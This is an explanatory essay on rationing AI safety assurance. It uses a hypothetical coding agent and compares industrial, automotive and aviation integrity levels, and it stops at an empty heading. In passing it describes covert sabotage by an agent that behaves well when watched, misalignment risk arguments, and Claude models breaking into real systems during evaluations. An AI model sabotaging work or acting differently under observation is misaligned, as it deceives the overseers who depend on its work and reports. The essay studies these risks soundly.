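# Deciding which AI safety properties deserve expensive assurance and which can stay heuristic

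## What does it mean to assure a safety property, and why is the effort rationed?

AI safety assurance means showing, with good reasons, that an AI system will always do certain things and never do others. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have assured their systems this way for decades. The strongest methods include mathematical proof, very large-scale testing and inspection of a model's internal workings. These methods take so much skilled labour, computing and time that no developer can apply them to every property it wants a system to have. Developers must therefore decide where to use them and where evidence that takes less effort to gather will do.

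A hypothetical software firm faces this decision in miniature. It has installed a coding agent, that is, an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks of many steps with little human help. The agent runs on a language model that the firm rents from an AI company. It reads the firm's code, runs commands, proposes changes and answers engineers' questions, and when it hunts for a bug it can open a database of customer records. The firm wants five things of it:

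- **Polite replies.** The agent never insults or belittles the people who work with it.
- **Correct code.** The changes it proposes always do what the engineer asked for.
- **No leak of customer data.** The agent never sends customer records outside the company.
- **A working emergency stop.** When an authorised person presses stop, the agent always halts, whatever it is in the middle of.
- **No covert sabotage.** The agent never plants a flaw in the code while presenting the work as sound.

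Each of these is a safety property, meaning something a system must always or never do. This is a little broader than the ordinary use of the term, since a curt reply doesn't do much harm. Putting all five in the same form helps because the firm will pay for evidence about each from one budget.

### Property, claim and evidence

The property is the requirement, and it can be written into a contract before anyone has built the agent. The claim is the assertion that a particular agent meets the requirement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "Our agent does not leak" is too vague to be true or false. A usable claim would name the version of the model, list the websites the agent can reach, and assert that under those conditions it sends no customer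 record to an outside address. Evidence consists of facts gathered to support the claim, such as the record of a thousand trial tasks in which testers planted fake customer records and watched the outgoing traffic.

The claim can be false even if all thousand trials pass, because the agent may leak data on a kind of task that no tester thought of. It can also be true without anyone having evidence for it. A vendor's promise that its product keeps data private restates the claim without adding evidence.

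Lee and colleagues describe an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The thousand clean trials support the claim only if the trial tasks resemble the firm's real work and the monitoring would have caught a leak. Either assumption could be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The testers had presumably assumed that people would ask in ordinary writing.

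Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out the steps of an argument of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026). The argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One of its eight numbered claims is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, scrutiny of the training the company used, and a direct assessment of the models. Two of the subclaims reach only "somewhat unlikely" and the other two "unlikely". Because the conclusion is firmer than any single subclaim, a sceptical reader should check whether the four share a weakness. If they do, their combined support is much weaker than that of four independent findings.

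Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but had no independent access to the underlying evidence.

### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a property, together with the work that produces that confidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a system as assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, with a specified frequency such as once in a million demands.

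Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the recent work that has made AI systems more reliable, but they deny that it amounts to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. Suppose the AI company retrains the model and the coding agent leaks less often than before. The agent has improved, but the company still has no assurance unless someone can say how rarely the agent now leaks and justify that figure.

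Song and colleagues also count specification and validation as part of assurance. Specification means defining precisely the behaviour that people want, and validation means checking that this definition meets their needs. Both take effort before any testing starts. A firm that wants to stop an agent from leaking customer records, for example, has to decide whether an error log containing one customer's e-mail address counts as a customer record. If its specification covers only copies of whole database entries, the agent can satisfy it and still leak the address. "Correct code" is even harder to specify, since engineers seldom write down everything they expect of a change.

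The usual way to present assurance is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, set out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. It has four parts:

- objectives that the system must meet;
- arguments that it meets them;
- evidence for the arguments;
- a scope within which the whole thing holds.

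The system is presumed unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. Typically the developer writes the argument, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. The developer has to explain why following good practices leaves the risk acceptably low, and a list of the practices alone does not qualify.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In that tradition, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. Too often, they argue, the case for an AI model is written at the end of development and states little more than that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because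 of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one step in the argument. A case that leaves out those decisions risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a choice already made.

The criticism fits the coding agent fairly well. The firm let the agent open the customer database before anyone tested it for leaks, and that decision probably affects the danger more than any test on the finished product. Safety cases have doubters in older industries too. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

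OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines require another team member to write a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, which the training team must answer.

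### Three costly kinds of evidence, and the cheaper kind

The evidence in a safety case can be strong or weak. Lee and colleagues sort it into seven families, from field data to expert opinion. Formal proof, exhaustive or very large-scale testing, and expert audits of a model's internals are especially expensive, and the term "expensive assurance" refers to all three.

A formal proof derives the property by logic from a mathematical description of the system. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even for any whole numbers a and b. The proof covers infinitely many pairs, so nobody needs to test them individually. Formal methods appeal to engineers for the same reason, since, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, they can in principle examine all cases within some context. But somebody must state exactly what the system does and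 what counts as failure, and the proof holds only for what they wrote down. If the description of the coding agent leaves out its ability to send e-mail, a proof that it cannot leak does not rule out leaks by e-mail.

Exhaustive testing tries every case. A bicycle padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and a person who spends two seconds on each can confirm in under six hours that only one opens it. With eight dials, the same check would take more than six years. A coding agent accepts any request that anyone can type, so the number of possible cases is unlimited. Testers instead use very large samples that resemble real use, and they use statistics to work out how large a sample must be.

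In an interpretability audit, specialists examine the computations inside a model for evidence about a property. This is most appealing where good behaviour is weak evidence, as with covert sabotage, since a saboteur behaves well under observation. Unlike a mechanic inspecting an engine, auditors do not start out knowing what each part is for, because developers train a neural network rather than design its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result as opaque to detailed understanding. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort working out what they are looking at.

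Any less demanding method provides heuristic evidence. These methods include sample tests, red-teaming (in which people try to provoke a failure), user reports and expert judgement. Such evidence is weaker than proof and guarantees nothing, but a careful person may have excellent reasons to choose it.

Anthropic's search for security incidents in 2026 is a good example. During cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration error had left some Claude models connected to the open internet, and they had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose such cases quickly, so it had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. It reported three incidents. In August, a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts.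 A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The quick search was a sensible choice when speed mattered. It supported the claim that at least three incidents had happened, but not that there were no others. Even the much larger second search does not provide a guarantee, because it relied on the first pass to recognise the signs and on Claude to judge what they meant.

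### Why nobody can pay for the best evidence everywhere

Expert time is the first resource to run out. Few people can write a software proof or read a model's internals, and reviewers are also scarce. Buhl and colleagues name limited capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles to using them. METR's reviews vary a lot in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", but for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers cannot examine every claim in every report that closely.

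Computing power is the next constraint, because large test campaigns and constant monitoring use the same chips that developers need to train models and serve customers. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a noticeable computing overhead. Monitoring can stop bad actions as well as produce evidence, but it uses the same computing power for either purpose.

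Assurance also takes time, and a product earns nothing while its release is delayed to gather evidence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The software firm would face the same pressure on a smaller scale, with engineers asking every week why they cannot use the agent yet.

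Assurance evidence also goes out of date. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. Lee and colleagues conclude that such changes "invalidate static evidence". They also point out that the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The coding agent depends on such a model. If the firm pays for an audit of the model's internals in March and the AI company replaces the model in May, the firm must pay for another audit or argue that the old findings still apply.

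Some developers plan for this. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a discovery that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, reportedly triggers a plan to pause every training run that depends on that case.

### Who bears the risk of a low standard

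For each of the five properties, then, the firm has to decide what evidence it will require before the agent starts work, and who bears the risk if that standard is too low. Managers make the choice and the firm keeps the savings, but other people often bear the losses. Engineers have to put up with a rude agent, though they can complain. If customer records leak, the harm falls on customers, who had no say in the testing and probably didn't know an agent could read their data. Sabotaged code ends up wherever the firm's software is used.

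Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same difficulty in staged release, where a developer deploys a few copies of a system and extends its use as failure-free experience accumulates. The first users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical, provided the developer had justified confidence from the start that the initial risk was tolerable. A firm that deploys its agent on thin evidence and intends to learn from experience cannot use that defence, since it is relying on its first customers to supply evidence it chose not to gather beforehand.

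## How do other safety-critical industries decide how much rigour a function gets?

Makers of chemical plants, cars and aircraft also build things that can harm people who had no say in the testing, and they cannot gather the best evidence for every part either. Their engineers work out what would happen if each function failed, grade the function accordingly, and look up how much development and checking that grade requires. Each grade is an assurance tier, a class of functions that must all meet the same standard of evidence.

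Industries use different criteria to decide how much rigour a function needs. Plant engineers ask how much risk the function has to remove. Car engineers also ask whether a driver could recover if it failed, and aircraft engineers look mainly at the worst outcome a failure could cause.

### Industrial plants: how much risk must the function remove?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, explains how engineers use hazards to set a safety integrity level (SIL). They start with the equipment and its ordinary control system, list the hazards and estimate the risk of each. If a risk is too high, they can redesign the equipment and begin again. If they add protection instead, they write a safety requirement that states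 what the protection must do and how reliably it must do it. The required reliability is the SIL.

In a hypothetical chemical tank with only a control system, the pressure would reach a dangerous level about once in ten years. The company has decided that it can tolerate a burst tank once in 50,000 years. An automatic shut-off may therefore fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed (2 × 10⁻⁴), which makes it a SIL 3 function.

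| SIL | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | Rare demands: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The right-hand column is for functions the plant needs no more than once a year, such as the shut-off. The middle column is for functions that run continuously. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the loosest that SIL 1 allows, means one dangerous failure in about 11 years of operation. The strictest rate in the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, means one in about 114,000 years.

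The arithmetic for the tank works only if the control system and the shut-off fail independently. If both use the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor can cause the dangerous rise and also keep the shut-off from triggering. Redmill wants a very strong argument for independence before anyone relies on such a calculation.

Engineers use the SIL to decide how to build the function. For simple hardware that wears out, they can often estimate a failure rate from records of similar parts and compare it with the SIL's band. Software failures come instead from mistakes in the specification or design, and nobody can calculate in advance how often the remaining mistakes will cause a failure. For software, the SIL therefore sets how carefully developers must work.

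Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 requires sound basic practice: a quality system, a repeatable and documented process, thorough checking, records of decisions and results, and an independent assessment. Higher SILs require more rigour, and tables in the standard mark techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) gives module testing, programming rules, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and formal proof as examples.

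Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, explain that when one component carries several functions, as is often the case, developers must build all of it to the highest level of rigour that any of those functions requires, unless they keep the functions far enough apart. This rule makes separation worth paying for. If the software firm put the emergency stop inside the same program as its coding agent, the whole program would need as much evidence as the stop. The firm could avoid that expense by putting the stop on separate hardware that cuts the agent's power and connections.

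### Cars: could the driver recover?

The same failure may be harmless in a car park and fatal on a motorway, so car makers have to consider the situation as well as the fault. A 1994 industry guideline, which Redmill also describes, accounted for both by rating failures only on how much control of the car its occupants would lose. Levels ran from 0, for a nuisance, to 4, for an uncontrollable vehicle.

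ISO 26262, the standard that car makers use now, keeps controllability and adds two other factors. Engineers rate each failure, in each driving situation, on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (a common one, which takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

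The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The official table is equivalent to adding the ratings' numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. At 6 or below, the maker's normal quality management is enough.

Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes the car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. If it brakes fully on a motorway with nothing in the way, a car behind may hit it at high speed, so engineers might rate the severity S3. Motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. The driver can do little about the braking, and the driver behind has almost no time to react, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, and the maker must guard against false braking to ASIL D.

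Now suppose the designers add a limiter that allows only short, gentle automatic braking at motorway speed. Nearly every following driver could cope with that, so controllability improves to C1, the total falls to 8, and the obstacle detector needs only ASIL B. The strict requirement now applies to the limiter, which must prevent harder or longer braking without fail, but a limiter is far easier to assure than a detector.

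In automatic emergency braking, failing to brake for a real obstacle may well get a lower rating than false braking, because the driver is still supposed to be watching the road. Engineers therefore rate each type of failure separately instead of giving the whole function one rating based on its importance.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that no authority certifies a car's individual equipment and that makers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. It adds that the standard covers only harm from components that fail, so it misses cases such as an emergency brake mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian while every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations and explicitly includes functions that use machine learning. Engineers who follow it classify driving situations by whether they are safe and whether they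 are known, then search repeatedly for unknown unsafe ones until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

### Aircraft software: how bad is the worst outcome?

Aircraft engineers rate the effect of losing a function on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. According to Delseny and colleagues, this rating and any backup in the design determine how rigorously the makers must develop the function.

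The software standard DO-178C has five levels, each with a list of objectives. These are results the developer must demonstrate, for example that the code does what the requirements describe. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
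| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most steeply from level D to level C, where it more than doubles. Moving from B to A adds only two objectives, but the number that need an independent checker rises by twelve, so independent checking accounts for much of the additional effort near the top of the scale.

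One of the two objectives that apply only at level A sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program unlocks a cabin door only if the aircraft is on the ground and the cabin pressure has equalised. At level C, the tests must run every instruction, and one test in which the door unlocks may be enough. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision, so the developer adds a test in which the door stays locked. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the ground condition false, and one with only the pressure condition false. One more test adds little work, but flight software contains thousands of decisions, some of which combine many conditions.

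An aircraft software level carries no numerical failure rate. Habli and colleagues quote a warning to safety engineers in DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, against deriving one from the level. The level depends on the severity rating assigned at the start, which Boeing set too low for a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

### Do higher levels lead to fewer failures?

All three schemes rest on the belief that stricter work produces safer products. Engineers have argued about this for decades, and some of the confusion comes from people thinking a level implies more than it does.

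Redmill argues that following the SIL 3 process does not guarantee a SIL 3 system, although teams typically assume it does when a customer requires SIL 3. Experts chose the techniques for each level by judging what seemed reasonable, and a team can follow them faithfully and still miss the target failure rate. Even when a software-based system meets its target, nobody can normally prove it.

Suppliers add to the confusion when they advertise "a SIL 3 pump", since a SIL belongs to a function in a particular plant. Someone also told Redmill that two SIL 2s make a SIL 3 under IEC 61508, which had no such rule. A British defence standard did allow some combinations like this, under strict conditions such as independence.

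A safety integrity level (SIL) can also distract engineers from the analysis that should come before it. A fire protection system is dangerous if it misses a fire, but also if it releases a smothering agent into a crowded room when there is no fire. Redmill complains that most advice on SILs ignores hazards that the safety system itself creates. He also describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. Staff needed about an hour to restart it, and meanwhile controllers had only an antiquated radio system for talking to pilots. A SIL reflects how rarely a function should fail, but in this case the time to recover mattered just as much.

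Bishop's more basic objection is that IEC 61508 has no technical basis for pairing sets of software techniques with failure rates. A given set of techniques tends to leave a certain number of faults per thousand lines of code. Good commercial practice leaves about 3, which means about 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in a program of a million. The same techniques can hardly guarantee the same failure rate for both programs.

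Bishop uses a worst-case formula to get from the number of faults to a failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour. The chance that it stays hidden through T hours of testing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.72, so on average it contributes r × e^(−rT) to the failure rate afterwards. This contribution is small if the fault causes failures very rarely, or so often that testing will almost certainly reveal it. Its maximum is 1/(eT), when r = 1/T. With N faults, the failure rate is therefore at most N/(eT). This holds if the tests resemble real use and the developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

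Bishop applied the formula to a real safety-related program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

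The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst-case estimate may have been too pessimistic. But Bishop thinks the true failure rate is at most about ten times lower than the formula gives, which would still leave the program well short of SIL 1. The program was safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards limited the harm its failures could do. By the same estimate, a 10,000-line program from the same process would have met SIL 1, which is a good reason to keep the most critical parts of a system small.

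Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, wanted engineers to abandon safety integrity levels (SILs). The paper cites a study by German and Mooney, who ran static analysis on level A and B avionics software. They found one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of C, and as few as one in 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed to make checking easier. About 1% of the defects had safety implications. Level A code was not significantly better than level B, and the choice of language seems to have mattered much more.

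However, this is a weak test of the levels as a whole. Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives in the current edition, so similar defect rates are not surprising. Comparing level A with level D would be more revealing.

Thomas also questions why companies reserve rigorous methods for critical functions, arguing that the methods that actually reduce defects should be used at every level because they save money. Developers who use them spend less on correcting mistakes. This argument is most convincing for software written from a precise specification, and language model developers have no comparable specification.

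Failures in service are better evidence than defects in code, but companies seldom publish them. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, worked around this problem for railway signalling. The paper covers SIL 4 control units on board trains and four makes of SIL 4 interlocking, the systems that stop signallers from setting conflicting routes. Short estimated how many units were in service from published documents and suppliers' figures. One make of interlocking, for example, had about 750 installations by 2007. Short assumed that the numbers had grown steadily, deducted the hours when trains stand idle, and arrived at a total of 710 million equipment-hours.

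No unsafe failure of this equipment was known to have caused an accident. A clean record over a limited time does not show that the accident rate is zero, so Short calculated the rate as if one accident had happened. That gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

Most unsafe failures do not cause an accident, often because no other train is nearby. Short estimated how many occur for each accident by using data on a similar danger, trains that pass a signal at red. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, there were about 500 potentially dangerous cases of this for every accident. Allowing for 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, Short concluded that the equipment has between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour. This is the SIL 2 band, two levels below the makers' claim.

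The figure is closer to an upper bound than a measurement, because Short had to assume an accident that never happened and could count only part of the equipment in service. The count leaves out other makes of interlocking, trackside units, axle-counting train detectors, and all metro systems. When Short added plausible numbers for the missing equipment (twice as many interlocking hours, plus 25 trackside units and 25 axle-counting devices for each interlocking), the estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, just at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Short calls this a conjecture, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the guessed numbers. We cannot tell from the data whether SIL 4 equipment meets its target.

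Defenders of the levels still have a reasonable case. The railway equipment has an excellent accident record, whatever its exact failure rate. Habli and colleagues mention a study suggesting that aviation software in operation fails at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Bishop accepts that each step up in SIL calls for a tenfold cut in dangerous faults, which partly justifies the extra rigour, although it is hard to say how much each technique contributes.

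Habli and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that a good process necessarily leads to a good product, but agree that it makes test results and proofs more trustworthy. They find no argument connecting those results to the particular safety function, and they want developers to write one down. In practice, this means adding a safety case to the levels.

On this evidence, levels are useful for deciding which functions deserve more work, but they don't reliably predict how often a function will fail. The software firm could reasonably put "no leak of customer data" at a higher level than "polite replies", but this wouldn't justify telling customers that the higher level makes leaks a thousand times rarer.

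### Can a machine-learning system have a SIL?

The technique tables in these standards assume that people write software instruction by instruction, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a means of correcting faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue that an AI system can need a safety integrity level (SIL) like any other system. A SIL depends on what happens when the system fails, so engineers can determine it without examining how the system works internally. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would surely need a SIL, but an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not.

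It is much harder to show that an AI system meets its SIL. Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a model's errors like random hardware failures and giving them a share of the failures that the level permits. At SIL 1, a function that is rarely needed may fail on up to 10% of demands. In their example, the hardware and the model each get 5%. Half of the model's share covers its expected errors, and the other half covers the chance that the error estimate is wrong, since it comes from a limited sample. At SIL 4, the hardware and the model together could fail on at most 0.01% of demands.

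Their model only sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, and they assume they know what kind of statistical distribution it follows. The mathematics is still complicated. Nobody has a comparable description of all the requests engineers might type to a coding agent.

Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid this burden. A company can use AI only where its mistakes do no serious harm, or it can add a simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, that checks every potentially dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones. The limiter on the emergency brake uses the second approach.

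Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that anyone can extend the SIL tables to machine learning. A new table would have to list techniques that work as well for AI as the old ones do for ordinary software at the same SIL, but the standards contain no measure of how well the old techniques work. The models that Adler and Klaes had in mind also typically misclassified between one case in 10 and one in 1,000, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

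They propose replacing the table with an assurance case, the general form of the safety case. The developer would first have to show that ordinary software could hardly do the job, and that the design limits the harm from the model's errors as far as practicable. The developer would then have to show that dangerous errors by the model have been made as unlikely as practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a stated target. After release, measurements would show whether the assumptions hold. For example, if the case for a mobile robot assumes that it will rarely meet cyclists, the operator can count how many it meets.

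Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases with industry experts, accident insurers and members of standards committees, and they report several difficulties. Two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, and there is no accepted way to measure confidence in an argument. Suppliers worry about revealing trade secrets. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well, and a checklist can be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning. An assurance case lets a developer concentrate on what makes the system safer, but it takes up scarce expert time.

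*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, concludes that machine-learning components still fall short of safety-critical standards. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations, which may be the dangerous ones, to improve it in common ones. As a remedy, the report describes development by scenario, in which engineers list the situations the system will meet and require lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. This would, in effect, vary the level of rigour within a single model.

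Standards bodies have meanwhile begun to grade AI systems by technology and use. The scheme appears in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical text. It has three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards.
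- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

A system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong in Class I, while the learned model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

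The other half of the scheme is the usage level. Level A covers AI that operates inside a safety system, and level B covers AI that developers use only while building one. Both levels are subdivided by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the designers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that the AI cannot affect it.

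Class III technology has no accepted route to approval at levels A, B and C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to technology of any class. The coding agent's language model would probably fall into Class III. If the firm used the agent to write control software for a medical pump, the use would be level B, and the firm could not justify it under the scheme. If the emergency stop runs on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach, the agent is at level D with respect to the stop, and engineers can assure the stop as they would any other switch.

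The scheme is only an example in an advisory document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The British standards catalogue lists that document as current, but a successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. According to the proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the successor is needed because existing safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

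The successor has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* by DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 offers worked examples. The comment period on Part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Car makers already have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, from 2024. It covers the evidence a manufacturer needs for an assurance argument, so it comes closer to what Adler and Klaes wanted.

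None of these documents would grade all five of the software firm's properties. In IEC 61508 and TR 5469, harm means injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A leak of customer records would normally cause none of these directly, so preventing one would get no SIL, however many customers it affected. The firm can still grade functions by the consequences of failure, but it needs a broader scale of harm.

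## Which features of a failure should raise the standard of evidence?

Safety regulators have long had to compare different kinds of harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, often puts a money value on preventing deafness or a major injury by asking how society rates that harm relative to death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sets out this approach, also counts losses that have no market price, such as inconvenience. The software firm could price leaked records, faulty code and insults in a similar way. The prices would be rough, but they would put every failure on one scale, so the firm could ask why some failures cost so much more than others.

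### Severity, reversibility and detectability

Severity is how much harm a failure does. The people who create a risk are poorly placed to judge this alone, as HSE found after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths in such activities had been rare, but people expect a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of the young. The public therefore wanted a licensing scheme of the kind Britain normally reserves for dangers such as explosives factories and nuclear plants. Customers who trusted the software firm with their records may likewise think a leak worse than the firm's accountants would.

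Reversibility is how far people can undo the harm once they find the failure. If the coding agent breaks a program, engineers can restore yesterday's version in minutes. If it deletes the customer database, they can restore a backup, if one exists, and lose a day's entries. But once a stranger has copied the customer records, nobody can take them back.

Detectability is how likely people are to notice a failure, and how quickly. An engineer notices an insult at once but can miss a leak, because the original records stay in place and nothing looks wrong. Automation can make failures harder to notice. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) recalls a visit to a chemical company that had just built a central control room. The room gave the operators less control than the company had expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate trouble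 from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, but they couldn't smell or hear these changes from the control room.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula shows how these features interact:

loss per failure = r × (time to detect + time to repair) + K

Here r is the harm per day while the failure continues, and K is the harm that nobody can undo, however soon they notice the failure. Suppose the coding agent either introduces a bug that puts wrong amounts on invoices or sends the customer database to an outside address. These mistakes differ only in K. Each costs the firm $2,000 a day until it is over, and each takes two days to repair.

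| Failure | K | Loss if found after 20 days | Loss if found after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | $1,000 | $45,000 | $7,000 |
| Leaked records | $500,000 | $544,000 | $506,000 |

Faster detection saves $38,000 in each case, which is 84% of the loss from the invoices but only 7% of the loss from the leak. The firm can reasonably rely on sample tests before release and good monitoring afterwards for the invoices. Monitoring comes too late to help much with the leak, so the firm needs better evidence before release that the agent will not cause one.

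Irreversible harm that builds up gradually belongs in r. If the agent leaks ten customer records a day, the firm can't recover them, but stopping the leak on the second day still protects thousands of other customers.

Mild failures can also become expensive if nobody notices them. A planted flaw that costs $200 a day and stays hidden for two years does $146,000 of damage, about three times as much as was done by the invoice bug that took 20 days to find.

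Repair time deserves as much attention as detection time. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. As Shaw recounts, the company identified the flaw and distributed a repair within hours, but staff had to restart many of the machines by hand, so the disruption lasted for days. Estimates of the damage exceed $5 billion. Finding the flaw a few hours sooner would have saved only a small part of that. Testing the file before release or being able to restart the machines remotely would have saved far more. According to Shaw's summary, the company initially reasoned that it had validated its code in February and had since released only data.

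The low figure for the invoices also depends on somebody noticing the bug within a day. The firm should check this by planting a few wrong amounts and timing how long its staff take to find them. If they take three weeks, sample tests no longer look sufficient.

### Exposure and attack

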